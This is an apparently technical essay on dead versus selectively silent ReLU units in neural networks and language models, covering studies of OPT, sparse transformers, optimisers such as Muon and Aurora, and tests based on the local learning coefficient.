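When all the labels were random, this process continued until the hidden units became inactive on almost every input. Without biases, the weights shrank towards zero instead. Units without biases could not die because the inputs were symmetric about zero, and such a unit must be active on −x if it is inactive on x.

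The cube task shows that the same pressure towards sparsity can be useful. Each input is a point on the surface of one of two 60-dimensional cubes, one slightly smaller than the other. A simple solution uses one unit for each face of the larger cube, and each unit fires only when the input is close to its face. This solution is sparse, and noise that pushed the network towards sparsity also reduced its test error. In the experiment with random labels, there was no solution to find, and the noise killed the units. Silence increased in both cases, so the amount of silence does not distinguish them.

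### Detectors and dead units in the same layers

Large language models can contain both highly selective units and dead ones. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the units never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text and code. Nearly all the silent units were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

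The same half of the 66-billion-parameter model contained most of its 5,351 token detectors. Voita and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it met two conditions for a group of at most five tokens:

- the unit activated at least 95% of the time when one of the tokens appeared;
- the tokens accounted for at least 95% of the unit's activations.

One unit in the fifth layer, for example, responded to "weather" whether or not it was capitalized. It made continuations such as "patterns" and "conditions" more likely and "weather" itself less likely. Over 80% of the detectors also made the token that triggered them less likely. Other units responded to particular sequences of two or three tokens.

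The second condition matters because a unit's strongest responses can be misleading. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each unit of an image network in turn and measured the effect on the network's predictions. The 0.2% of images that activated a unit most strongly accounted for only about 1.5% of the unit's total effect. One unit responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals.

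Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle a limited number of simple patterns, such as individual words, so a large model can have a separate unit for many of them. This explains the detectors well but the silent units less directly, since those might be left over once the patterns have their detectors, or might have died before they came to detect a pattern. The layers with the most silent units were also those whose live units fired most rarely. Either a general downward pressure on activity or a surplus of units would produce this result.

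Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of the silent units may detect patterns missing from the sample. A unit that fires on one token in seven million could stay silent throughout a sample of 20 million tokens but fire about 15,000 times in 100 billion. Voita and colleagues also found units that activated only at the first few positions of a text. These units would look dead in a sample of passages cut from the middle of documents if the passages kept their original positions.

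T5 and OPT are both sparse, but the first layer of T5 had no dead units in a sample about fifty times smaller than OPT's. Sparsity therefore does not predict how many units are dead. Training choices can change that number even when the task stays the same, as with neuron death under Muon. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) also reports a higher share of dead units in a small transformer with RMSprop than with the other optimisers tested.

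### Sparsity by design

In some recent language models the sparsity is deliberate, and dead units are a side effect. Cetin and colleagues wanted sparse activations because a program can skip calculations that involve zeros. They used gated units with ReLU, each with output max(0, g)·u for two weighted sums g and u, and added a mild L1 penalty proportional to the average absolute value of the hidden activations.

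The main experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 hidden units per layer. Without the penalty, an average of 911 units per layer were active on each token. At the recommended strength of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the average fell to 29, or about 0.5% of the layer. But over 30% of the units, averaged across layers, were dead.

Cetin and colleagues count a unit as dead at a training step if it is silent on all of that step's roughly one million tokens, so a unit that fires once in ten million tokens would count as dead at about 90% of steps. They still describe the inactivity as permanent. Recovery is difficult because a unit whose g is negative on every token gets no gradient, like any dead ReLU unit, and has no bias that would let weight decay revive it.

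The penalty lowers an active unit's output unless that output improves the model's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Few units are useful early in training, so the penalty can easily silence them before they become useful. This fits with the finding that both the sparsity and the share of dead units settled after about 1,000 of the 30,000 training steps.

Cetin and colleagues tried two changes to training, and both almost eliminated dead units. The first gradually re-randomised dead units. After every step, it replaced the weights that produce g in those units with 90% of their old values plus 10% of new random values. The second trained without a penalty for 5,000 steps, then raised the penalty to 15 times the recommended strength over the next 5,000.

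| Training | Active units per token | Loss | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| Recommended penalty | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| Recommended penalty, dead units re-randomised | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |
| Stronger penalty, introduced late | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% |

The second and third rows make the best comparison because the penalty is the same. Re-randomising removed the dead units but left the average activity and the loss almost unchanged. The sparse activity therefore did not depend on dead units. To produce 29 active units per token, the live units must fire on an average of about 0.74% of tokens when 30% of the units are dead, and 0.51% when all are alive. The gain of 0.4 percentage points in accuracy may be due to chance.

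The dead units can still leave many of the model's weights free to vary. Each hidden unit has 6,144 weights, and the model has 28 layers, so if 30% of the units are dead, they hold about 290 million weights. If these units stay inactive by some margin on all the training data, small changes to those weights affect neither the prediction loss nor the penalty. This freedom would lower λ considerably, although the model with revived units predicts text equally well.

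Making a sparse network wider can also increase the share of dead units. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes small language models with enforced activation sparsity and counts a unit as dead if it activates on fewer than one in a million validation tokens. At the strictest sparsity setting, doubling the width of the hidden layers raised the share of dead units from 3.5% to 22.9%. At the larger width, loosening the sparsity setting reduced that share to 15.7%. The experimenters chose the narrower network for later work because it was the sparsest one with an acceptably low share of dead units.

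## Tests for telling accidental death from learned sparsity

The learning coefficient λ at a single checkpoint can't be used to tell why a unit is dead. It depends on the loss near the current weights, which is determined by the architecture, the weights and the data, and not on how training reached those weights. Suppose two networks have the same live weights and the same five units dead with a margin. A high learning rate killed the units in one network, while a penalty on activations slowly pushed their pre-activations below zero in the other. Both networks have the λ of the pruned network, which is 83 in the earlier example with 20 hidden units.

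The LLC estimates might still differ between the two networks, because a unit with a small margin is more likely to become active again during the random walk. But the margin doesn't reliably show why a unit became inactive, because an oversized step can leave its preactivation just below zero or far below it, and weight decay changes the margin afterwards.

Finding out why a unit is silent requires changing the data, the weights or the training recipe, or going back to earlier checkpoints. Six tests do this, each suited to a slightly different question.

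### A transformer that silenced most of its first layer

The most thorough case comes from Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*. They trained a six-layer transformer with 32,768 ReLU hidden units per layer to predict the next token in C4, a large collection of web text. They counted a unit as in use if it was active on at least one token in a batch of 8,192, and tracked the number of units in use over a million training steps.

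| Layer | In use in the first batch | Fell silent | Became active | In use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 83.8% | 0.05% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 15.6% | 1.7% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 22.5% | 2.6% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 20.2% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 10.6% | 8.5% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 3.8% | 12.2% | 95.6% |

In the first layer, 83.8% of the units (about 27,500) fell silent, and almost no silent units became active. In the last layer, more units became active than fell silent, so a unit that is silent on one batch early in training may become active later. The counts settled by about step 70,000.

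Wild and Anderson argue that the dynamics of training cause this inactivity, rather than accidents in which unusual batches push units' pre-activations below zero.

### Running other data

A unit may be silent only because the sample lacks the inputs it responds to. Hitchcock and Hoogland distinguish ReLUs that never activate because of their bias from those that never activate because of the data distribution. Running different data can activate the second kind.

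The simplest version of the test is to run more data of the same kind. In the first layer of the model Wild and Anderson studied, an average sequence of 512 tokens used 12.2% of the units and a batch of 16 sequences used 13.3%, an increase of only 9%. In the fifth layer, the share rose from 50.7% to 86.1%, an increase of 70%. A larger sample would probably activate many of the silent units in the fifth layer, but few in the first. The best evidence on different kinds of data is from Rnj-1, in which Dewulf and colleagues found that 99.8% of the units that were dead on educational web pages were also dead on three other datasets.

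For some units, the weights and bias alone are enough to show that no input can activate them. A standard normalisation layer outputs a vector of length at most √p, where p is the number of values, if its learned scale and offset are treated as part of the next layer's weights and biases. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a unit in that next layer with weights w and bias b has a weighted sum of at most |w|√p + b. With 1,000 inputs and |w| = 1, a unit whose bias is below −31.6 therefore cannot respond to any input. Few dead units are likely to meet such a strict condition.

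A unit's silence on every dataset could have either cause, since an oversized training step can lower its pre-activation so far that no ordinary input activates it. A response to new data can also mislead, because the dead unit max(0, x − 5) responds to x = 6 even though it learned nothing about that input in training. Removing the unit and measuring the change in loss on the inputs that activate it helps tell the two causes apart. Removing the detector for "in accordance" raises the loss on those inputs by 4.6, whereas removing a unit that responds by chance should on average change the loss little, or even lower it.

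### Removing the silent units

At step 50,000, Wild and Anderson recorded which units were silent on the current batch, about 30% of the network's hidden units. They forced these units to output zero for the remaining 950,000 steps. Accuracy throughout training was statistically indistinguishable from that of an unmasked run. When they masked the same share of units at random, performance collapsed.

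The silent units were therefore unnecessary, both for what the network computed at step 50,000 and for what it learned in the remaining 95% of training. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, either removing dead units every 1,000 steps or leaving them in place during training. The choice made almost no difference with Adam. With SGD plus momentum, it changed how many units the final network had lost but hardly changed its accuracy.

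However, masking provides little evidence about why a unit fell silent. If a silent unit never revives, the runs with and without the mask do the same calculations, even if the unit died by accident. The experiment showed that the silent units would not have come back and become useful, but it did not test what they would have done if they had never fallen silent.

The random control is also limited, because a network whose silent units had died by accident would pass it too. About 70% of the units were active at step 50,000, so a random mask removed about 30% of the active ones at once. The resulting collapse in accuracy confirms that the network depended on its active units and that the accuracy measurement was sensitive enough to show it.

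A mask based on 8,192 tokens also includes units that fire rarely. A unit that responds to one token in 100,000 has a 92% chance of being silent on such a batch. If removing it raises the loss on that token by 4.6, the average loss rises by 0.000046, which a comparison of two training runs would not detect. A test for rare detectors has to measure the loss on the text they respond to.

### Retraining at the width that was used

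A network that can do without 30% of its units may never have needed them. Wild and Anderson tested this by training a network of the standard width, counting the units in use in each layer at the end, and then training a new network from scratch with those layer sizes.

| Layer | First network: in use, of 32,768 | Share | Second network: in use | Share of its width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,455 | 22.7% | 1,364 | 18.2% |
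| 2 | 24,807 | 75.7% | 18,529 | 74.6% |
| 3 | 22,743 | 69.4% | 16,079 | 70.6% |
| 4 | 24,478 | 74.7% | 19,455 | 79.4% |
| 5 | 27,926 | 85.2% | 24,171 | 86.5% |
| 6 | 32,200 | 98.2% | 31,730 | 98.5% |

In the second network, a similar share of each layer became inactive again, and performance was substantially worse. If the first network had used as many units as the task needed, the second should have used nearly all its units.

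This is consistent with the masking result. The mask kept units that training had already selected from 32,768 randomly initialised units per layer. The second network started with only 7,455 newly initialised units in its first layer, and training again kept about a fifth of them. Wild and Anderson hypothesise that each layer can use only a certain fraction of its initial units for the features it tends to learn. If the second network had kept the same share as the first, 22.7%, its first layer would have ended with 1,692 units, not far from the actual 1,364.

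On this view, a unit that ends up silent may still have mattered early in training as one more candidate. Extra width can also help because of the geometry of the loss. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes an "embedding principle", by which the loss landscape of a wide network contains the critical points (points of zero slope) of all narrower ones. A local minimum of the narrow network can become a saddle point in the wide one, because the additional units add directions in which the loss falls. A network may therefore need more units to find a solution than to represent it.

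The rerun is strong evidence that the used width is not the needed width, but it does not show which of the missing units mattered. Wild and Anderson narrowed all six layers at once, so the drop in performance may have little to do with the first layer. The share of units in use also fell as width increased from 8,192 to 16,384 to 32,768 units per layer. This fits better with the idea that a network needs some minimum number of units and gains less from each further one than with a constant share.

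A more direct test would start the narrow network with the initial weights of the units that survived in the wide one. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues cite work on the "lottery ticket hypothesis" that found small subnetworks trainable to about the same performance as the full network. If the survivors trained equally well without the rest of their layer, the other units would have mattered only because they provided more random draws of initial weights.

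### Changing the training recipe

If the task requires a unit to be silent, changing the learning rate should not make it active. Wild and Anderson trained their transformer at four peak learning rates. The table shows the share of units in use at the end of training.

| Peak learning rate | First layer | Third layer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37.4% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| 0.002 | 24.8% | 63.5% | 72.2% |
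| 0.003 | 13.3% | 71.0% | 69.7% |
| 0.005 | 19.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |

With the same data and architecture, the first layer used almost three times as many units at a learning rate of 0.001 as at 0.003. The task evidently did not require much of the inactivity at 0.003. But larger steps did not kill more units in every layer, because use of the third layer rose with the learning rate. The rate at which the first layer used the fewest units also gave the best performance, so Wild and Anderson had chosen it for their main experiment.

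They base part of their case against accidental death on timing. Few units stopped activating in the first 8,000 steps, even though the learning rate peaked in that period, and many stopped soon afterwards. If unusual batches were the cause, they argue, deaths should be spread evenly over training or be most frequent when the learning rate is highest.

This is good evidence against that kind of accident, but weaker evidence against accidents in general. If the learning rate decays over the whole run of a million steps, it is still above 99% of its peak at step 50,000, so the units did not die in a period of small steps. But undirected noise would also produce a delay. In the random-walk model of Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, very few units reach the boundary at first, and many do later. The chance that a unit is dead is 0.2% when ηt is a tenth of w₀², and 32% when ηt equals w₀².

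The optimiser matters too. Under Muon, some units received almost no updates, and rescaling the updates eliminated that group on the same data. Training on random labels is another check, and the vision transformer trained this way still became sparse. So if units stay silent across many training recipes, their silence does not necessarily help with the task, because all the recipes may push activations down.

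Nor does silence that depends on the recipe have to be useless. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, show that the noise in gradient descent can draw a unit's incoming and outgoing weights to zero, and that this depends on how much the unit has to learn. They consider a single unit with one input, no bias and a smooth activation function σ, trained with noise of amplitude ζ added to the labels. The collapsed point attracts the weights if

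σ′(0)·ηζ²/2 > |Σ x_i y_i| / Σ x_i²

The right-hand side measures the signal in the data. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 with targets x/2, the signal is 0.5. If σ has a slope of 1 at zero, the condition holds once ηζ² exceeds 1. With targets of x/100, the signal is 0.01, and ηζ² only has to exceed 0.02. At ηζ² = 0.1, the condition holds for the weak signal but not for the strong one, so the noise can remove the unit with the weak signal. This can happen even though keeping the unit would lower the loss, because the collapsed point can attract the weights even when it is a saddle or a local maximum of the loss.

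Losing units in this way can improve performance on new data. Chen, Kunin and colleagues show that when a linear network learns from noisy examples, the noise suppresses the weakest patterns, which are often errors in the training data. They also trained two image networks at a high learning rate for different lengths of time before lowering it. Longer training at the high rate left fewer independent units (those neither close to zero nor near-copies of another unit) and gave higher final test accuracy. These networks used GELU, and the theorem does not cover ReLU, so the result is only an analogy for dead ReLU units. It does show that a unit's silence can depend on the learning rate and still help the network generalise.

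### Reviving the units

Masking silent units shows only whether the network depends on them as they are, so a second test is to revive them and see whether performance improves. ReDo, for example, gives dead units new incoming weights. If performance improves, the network had probably lost useful capacity. If the units stay active but performance doesn't improve, they were spare. If they fall silent again, the cause is still present.

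Cetin and colleagues continually re-randomised dead units in their sparse language models, which kept almost all units alive but barely changed the loss. By this test, those dead units were spare, at least at that level of activity. Cetin and colleagues still suggest, from preliminary results, that strategies against dead neurons could further improve sparse models.

Dewulf and colleagues' results look more favourable to revival. Their optimiser, Aurora, modifies Muon so that every unit in a tall layer receives an update of about the same size. It prevented neuron death in all their experiments. The table compares average scores on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning.

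| Optimiser | 340 million parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 45.6 | 56.0 |
| Muon with rescaled rows | 45.8 | 55.5 |
| Aurora | 46.4 | 57.2 |

Rescaling the rows of Muon's update also eliminated the dead units, but it slightly lowered the average score at 1.1 billion parameters. Aurora's gain at that size comes almost entirely from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many school and professional subjects, where the score rose from 29.7 to 38.8. Without MMLU, Aurora averages 59.8 and Muon 59.7.

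Aurora's advantage over Muon grew as the hidden layers became wider, as one would expect if Muon wasted more units in wider layers. But Aurora also changed the updates to the units that Muon kept active, and the optimiser can affect the loss without reviving any units. For example, calculating Muon's own update more precisely lowered the smaller model's loss from 2.607 to 2.577. A cleaner experiment would keep Muon, revive only the dead units, and compare the result with a network in which the same number of randomly chosen units had been reset.

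A failed revival can also mislead if it comes too late. If the live units have already learned to fit the data, the error δ is close to zero on every example, so the revived units receive almost no gradient. The revived units are redundant by then, though they may not have been when they died.

### Measuring the coefficient piece by piece

Estimating the LLC separately for parts of the network and parts of the data can reveal more about silent units. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines two refinements. The weight-refined LLC fixes all the weights outside a chosen group, so the random walk moves only within that group. The data-refined LLC computes the loss on a dataset the researcher chooses.

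They applied both to a small language model that had attention heads, which move information between tokens, but no hidden units. Two of its heads completed patterns that had occurred earlier in the text. At the end of training, the two heads had nearly identical weight-refined LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. When the experimenters switched off each head in turn, the head with the higher LLC on code mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters.

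Nobody has yet used this method to separate dead hidden units from rare detectors, but the earlier figures suggest how it could work. On ordinary text, a chain of 3,000 steps gave a reading of 0.02 for an outgoing weight of the "in accordance" detector, hardly different from a dead unit's 0. On a dataset containing only passages that end in that phrase, the detector would output 1 on every input and its reading would be 0.50, while a dead unit's would still be 0.

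However, one has to guess which dataset to use. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents a method that avoids this guess. It searches for directions in weight space that can be removed on some inputs without harm, and it identifies the relevant inputs automatically. The weights of a rare detector should be removable on most inputs, and those of a dead unit on all inputs.

Small groups of weights are hard to measure reliably. Shirodkar's estimates for a single dead unit were negative, and Wang and colleagues cannot guarantee that their values for transformers are accurate, although they expect the order to be right. Measuring on a new dataset is also difficult because the trained weights are usually not at a minimum of its loss. Using the behavioural loss would avoid this problem.

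Separate estimates show where the flatness is but not what caused it. Repeating them over many checkpoints helps more because it shows when the flatness appeared. Wang and colleagues also rely on whole curves, not just final values. A sudden drop right after a burst of large gradients would point to an oversized step, whereas a slow decline would fit a steady pressure such as weight decay or a penalty on activations.

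### What a drop in the coefficient means

When λ falls during training and part of the drop comes from dead units, the lower value can be interpreted as correct because the network has become simpler, or as an effect of the optimiser that gives no information about what the network has learned.

The first reading has a strong basis in theory. Bushnaq and colleagues treat λ as half the number of parameters that affect the function, and a dead unit's parameters do not affect it. Leaving the unit out also reduces the number of bits needed to describe the network. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves a link between λ and the length of such descriptions. Its LLC estimates for Pythia, a family of public language models, correlated closely with how compressible the models were.

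A fall in λ can also accompany a real change of algorithm. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and generalises only much later. They interpret grokking as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower λ, and their LLC estimates tracked the onset of generalisation.

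But Cullen and colleagues distinguish which solution the theory prefers from how training moves between solutions, and the second reading starts from this distinction. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, note that it remains a hypothesis that gradient descent ends up at the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. They found some support for it in a bracket task that two different algorithms solve perfectly. When they changed the training data to raise the λ of one solution relative to the other, the share of networks that learned each algorithm changed. λ helped to predict the choice of algorithm in that experiment, but when units die because of the learning rate or Muon's unequal updates, the drop in λ can be a by-product of a process that has nothing to do with λ.

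Accidental death can be hard to tell from learned sparsity. For example, Hoogland and colleagues regard the late drop in their regression transformer as a simplification of the model's computation, but say its mechanism is not fully clear. Over the same period, the model got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs, so the simplification did some harm.

Two cases help to distinguish accidental death from learned sparsity. Both use the network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, in which four hidden units are already dead. In the first case, 15 of the live units reproduce the target exactly, and the 16th is active but has an outgoing weight of zero. In the second case, the task requires all 16 live units, and losing one raises the loss (the average negative log likelihood) by 0.01. In both cases, the 16th unit then dies.

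| | Spare unit | Unit the task could have used |
|---|---|---|
| λ before | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| λ after | 83 | 83 |
| Change in loss | 0 | +0.01 |
| Change in free energy, 1,000 examples | −3.5 | −28 |
| Change in free energy, 1,000,000 examples | −6.9 | +9,924 |

For the spare unit, the first reading is right. The solution computes the same function more simply, and a Bayesian learner would prefer it however many examples there are. The lower λ is therefore not misleading, even though an oversized step may well have killed the unit.

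Whether a Bayesian learner would keep the useful unit depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 examples it would drop the unit, because the data are too few to justify the unit's parameters. With a million, it would keep the unit by an enormous margin. If a network trained by gradient descent on a million examples has still lost the unit, the training process must be the cause, as the second reading holds. The value of 83 still describes the remaining network correctly, but it would be wrong to infer that the network had found a simpler way to do the task, because it now does the task less well.

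λ after the death is 83 in both cases, so what separates them is whether a working 16th unit would lower the loss. Of the six tests, revival comes closest to measuring that. Wild and Anderson did not revive the silent units in their first layer. They left open whether a network could regain the value of that capacity, so it is uncertain which column of the table their transformer belongs in.

### Accident and purpose in gradient descent

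Gradient descent has no purposes, so calling a unit's silence "learned" is a claim about its cause. One reasonable definition is that the silence is learned if the unit fell silent because this lowered the loss, and would have fallen silent even without batch noise, large steps or the quirks of the optimiser. In principle, one can test this by resuming training from a checkpoint before the death, with smaller steps, larger batches or another optimiser, and checking whether the unit still falls silent. For plain SGD, one can also add up how much of the change in the unit's weighted sum came from the full gradient, from batch noise and from weight decay.

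By this definition, noise can account for many deaths. In an experiment with handwritten digits by Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, gradient noise alone killed about as many units as ordinary training did. The early downward drift that Li and colleagues described is harder to classify. It lowers the loss at the time, but it does so even when the labels are random, and a unit it silences early in training could have been useful later.

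A single step can combine both kinds of cause. In the one-unit network that died at a learning rate of 0.2, the task determined the direction of the step, because the outputs were too large and the incoming weight needed to shrink. But the learning rate made the step long enough to kill the unit, whereas a step a quarter as long would have greatly improved the fit.
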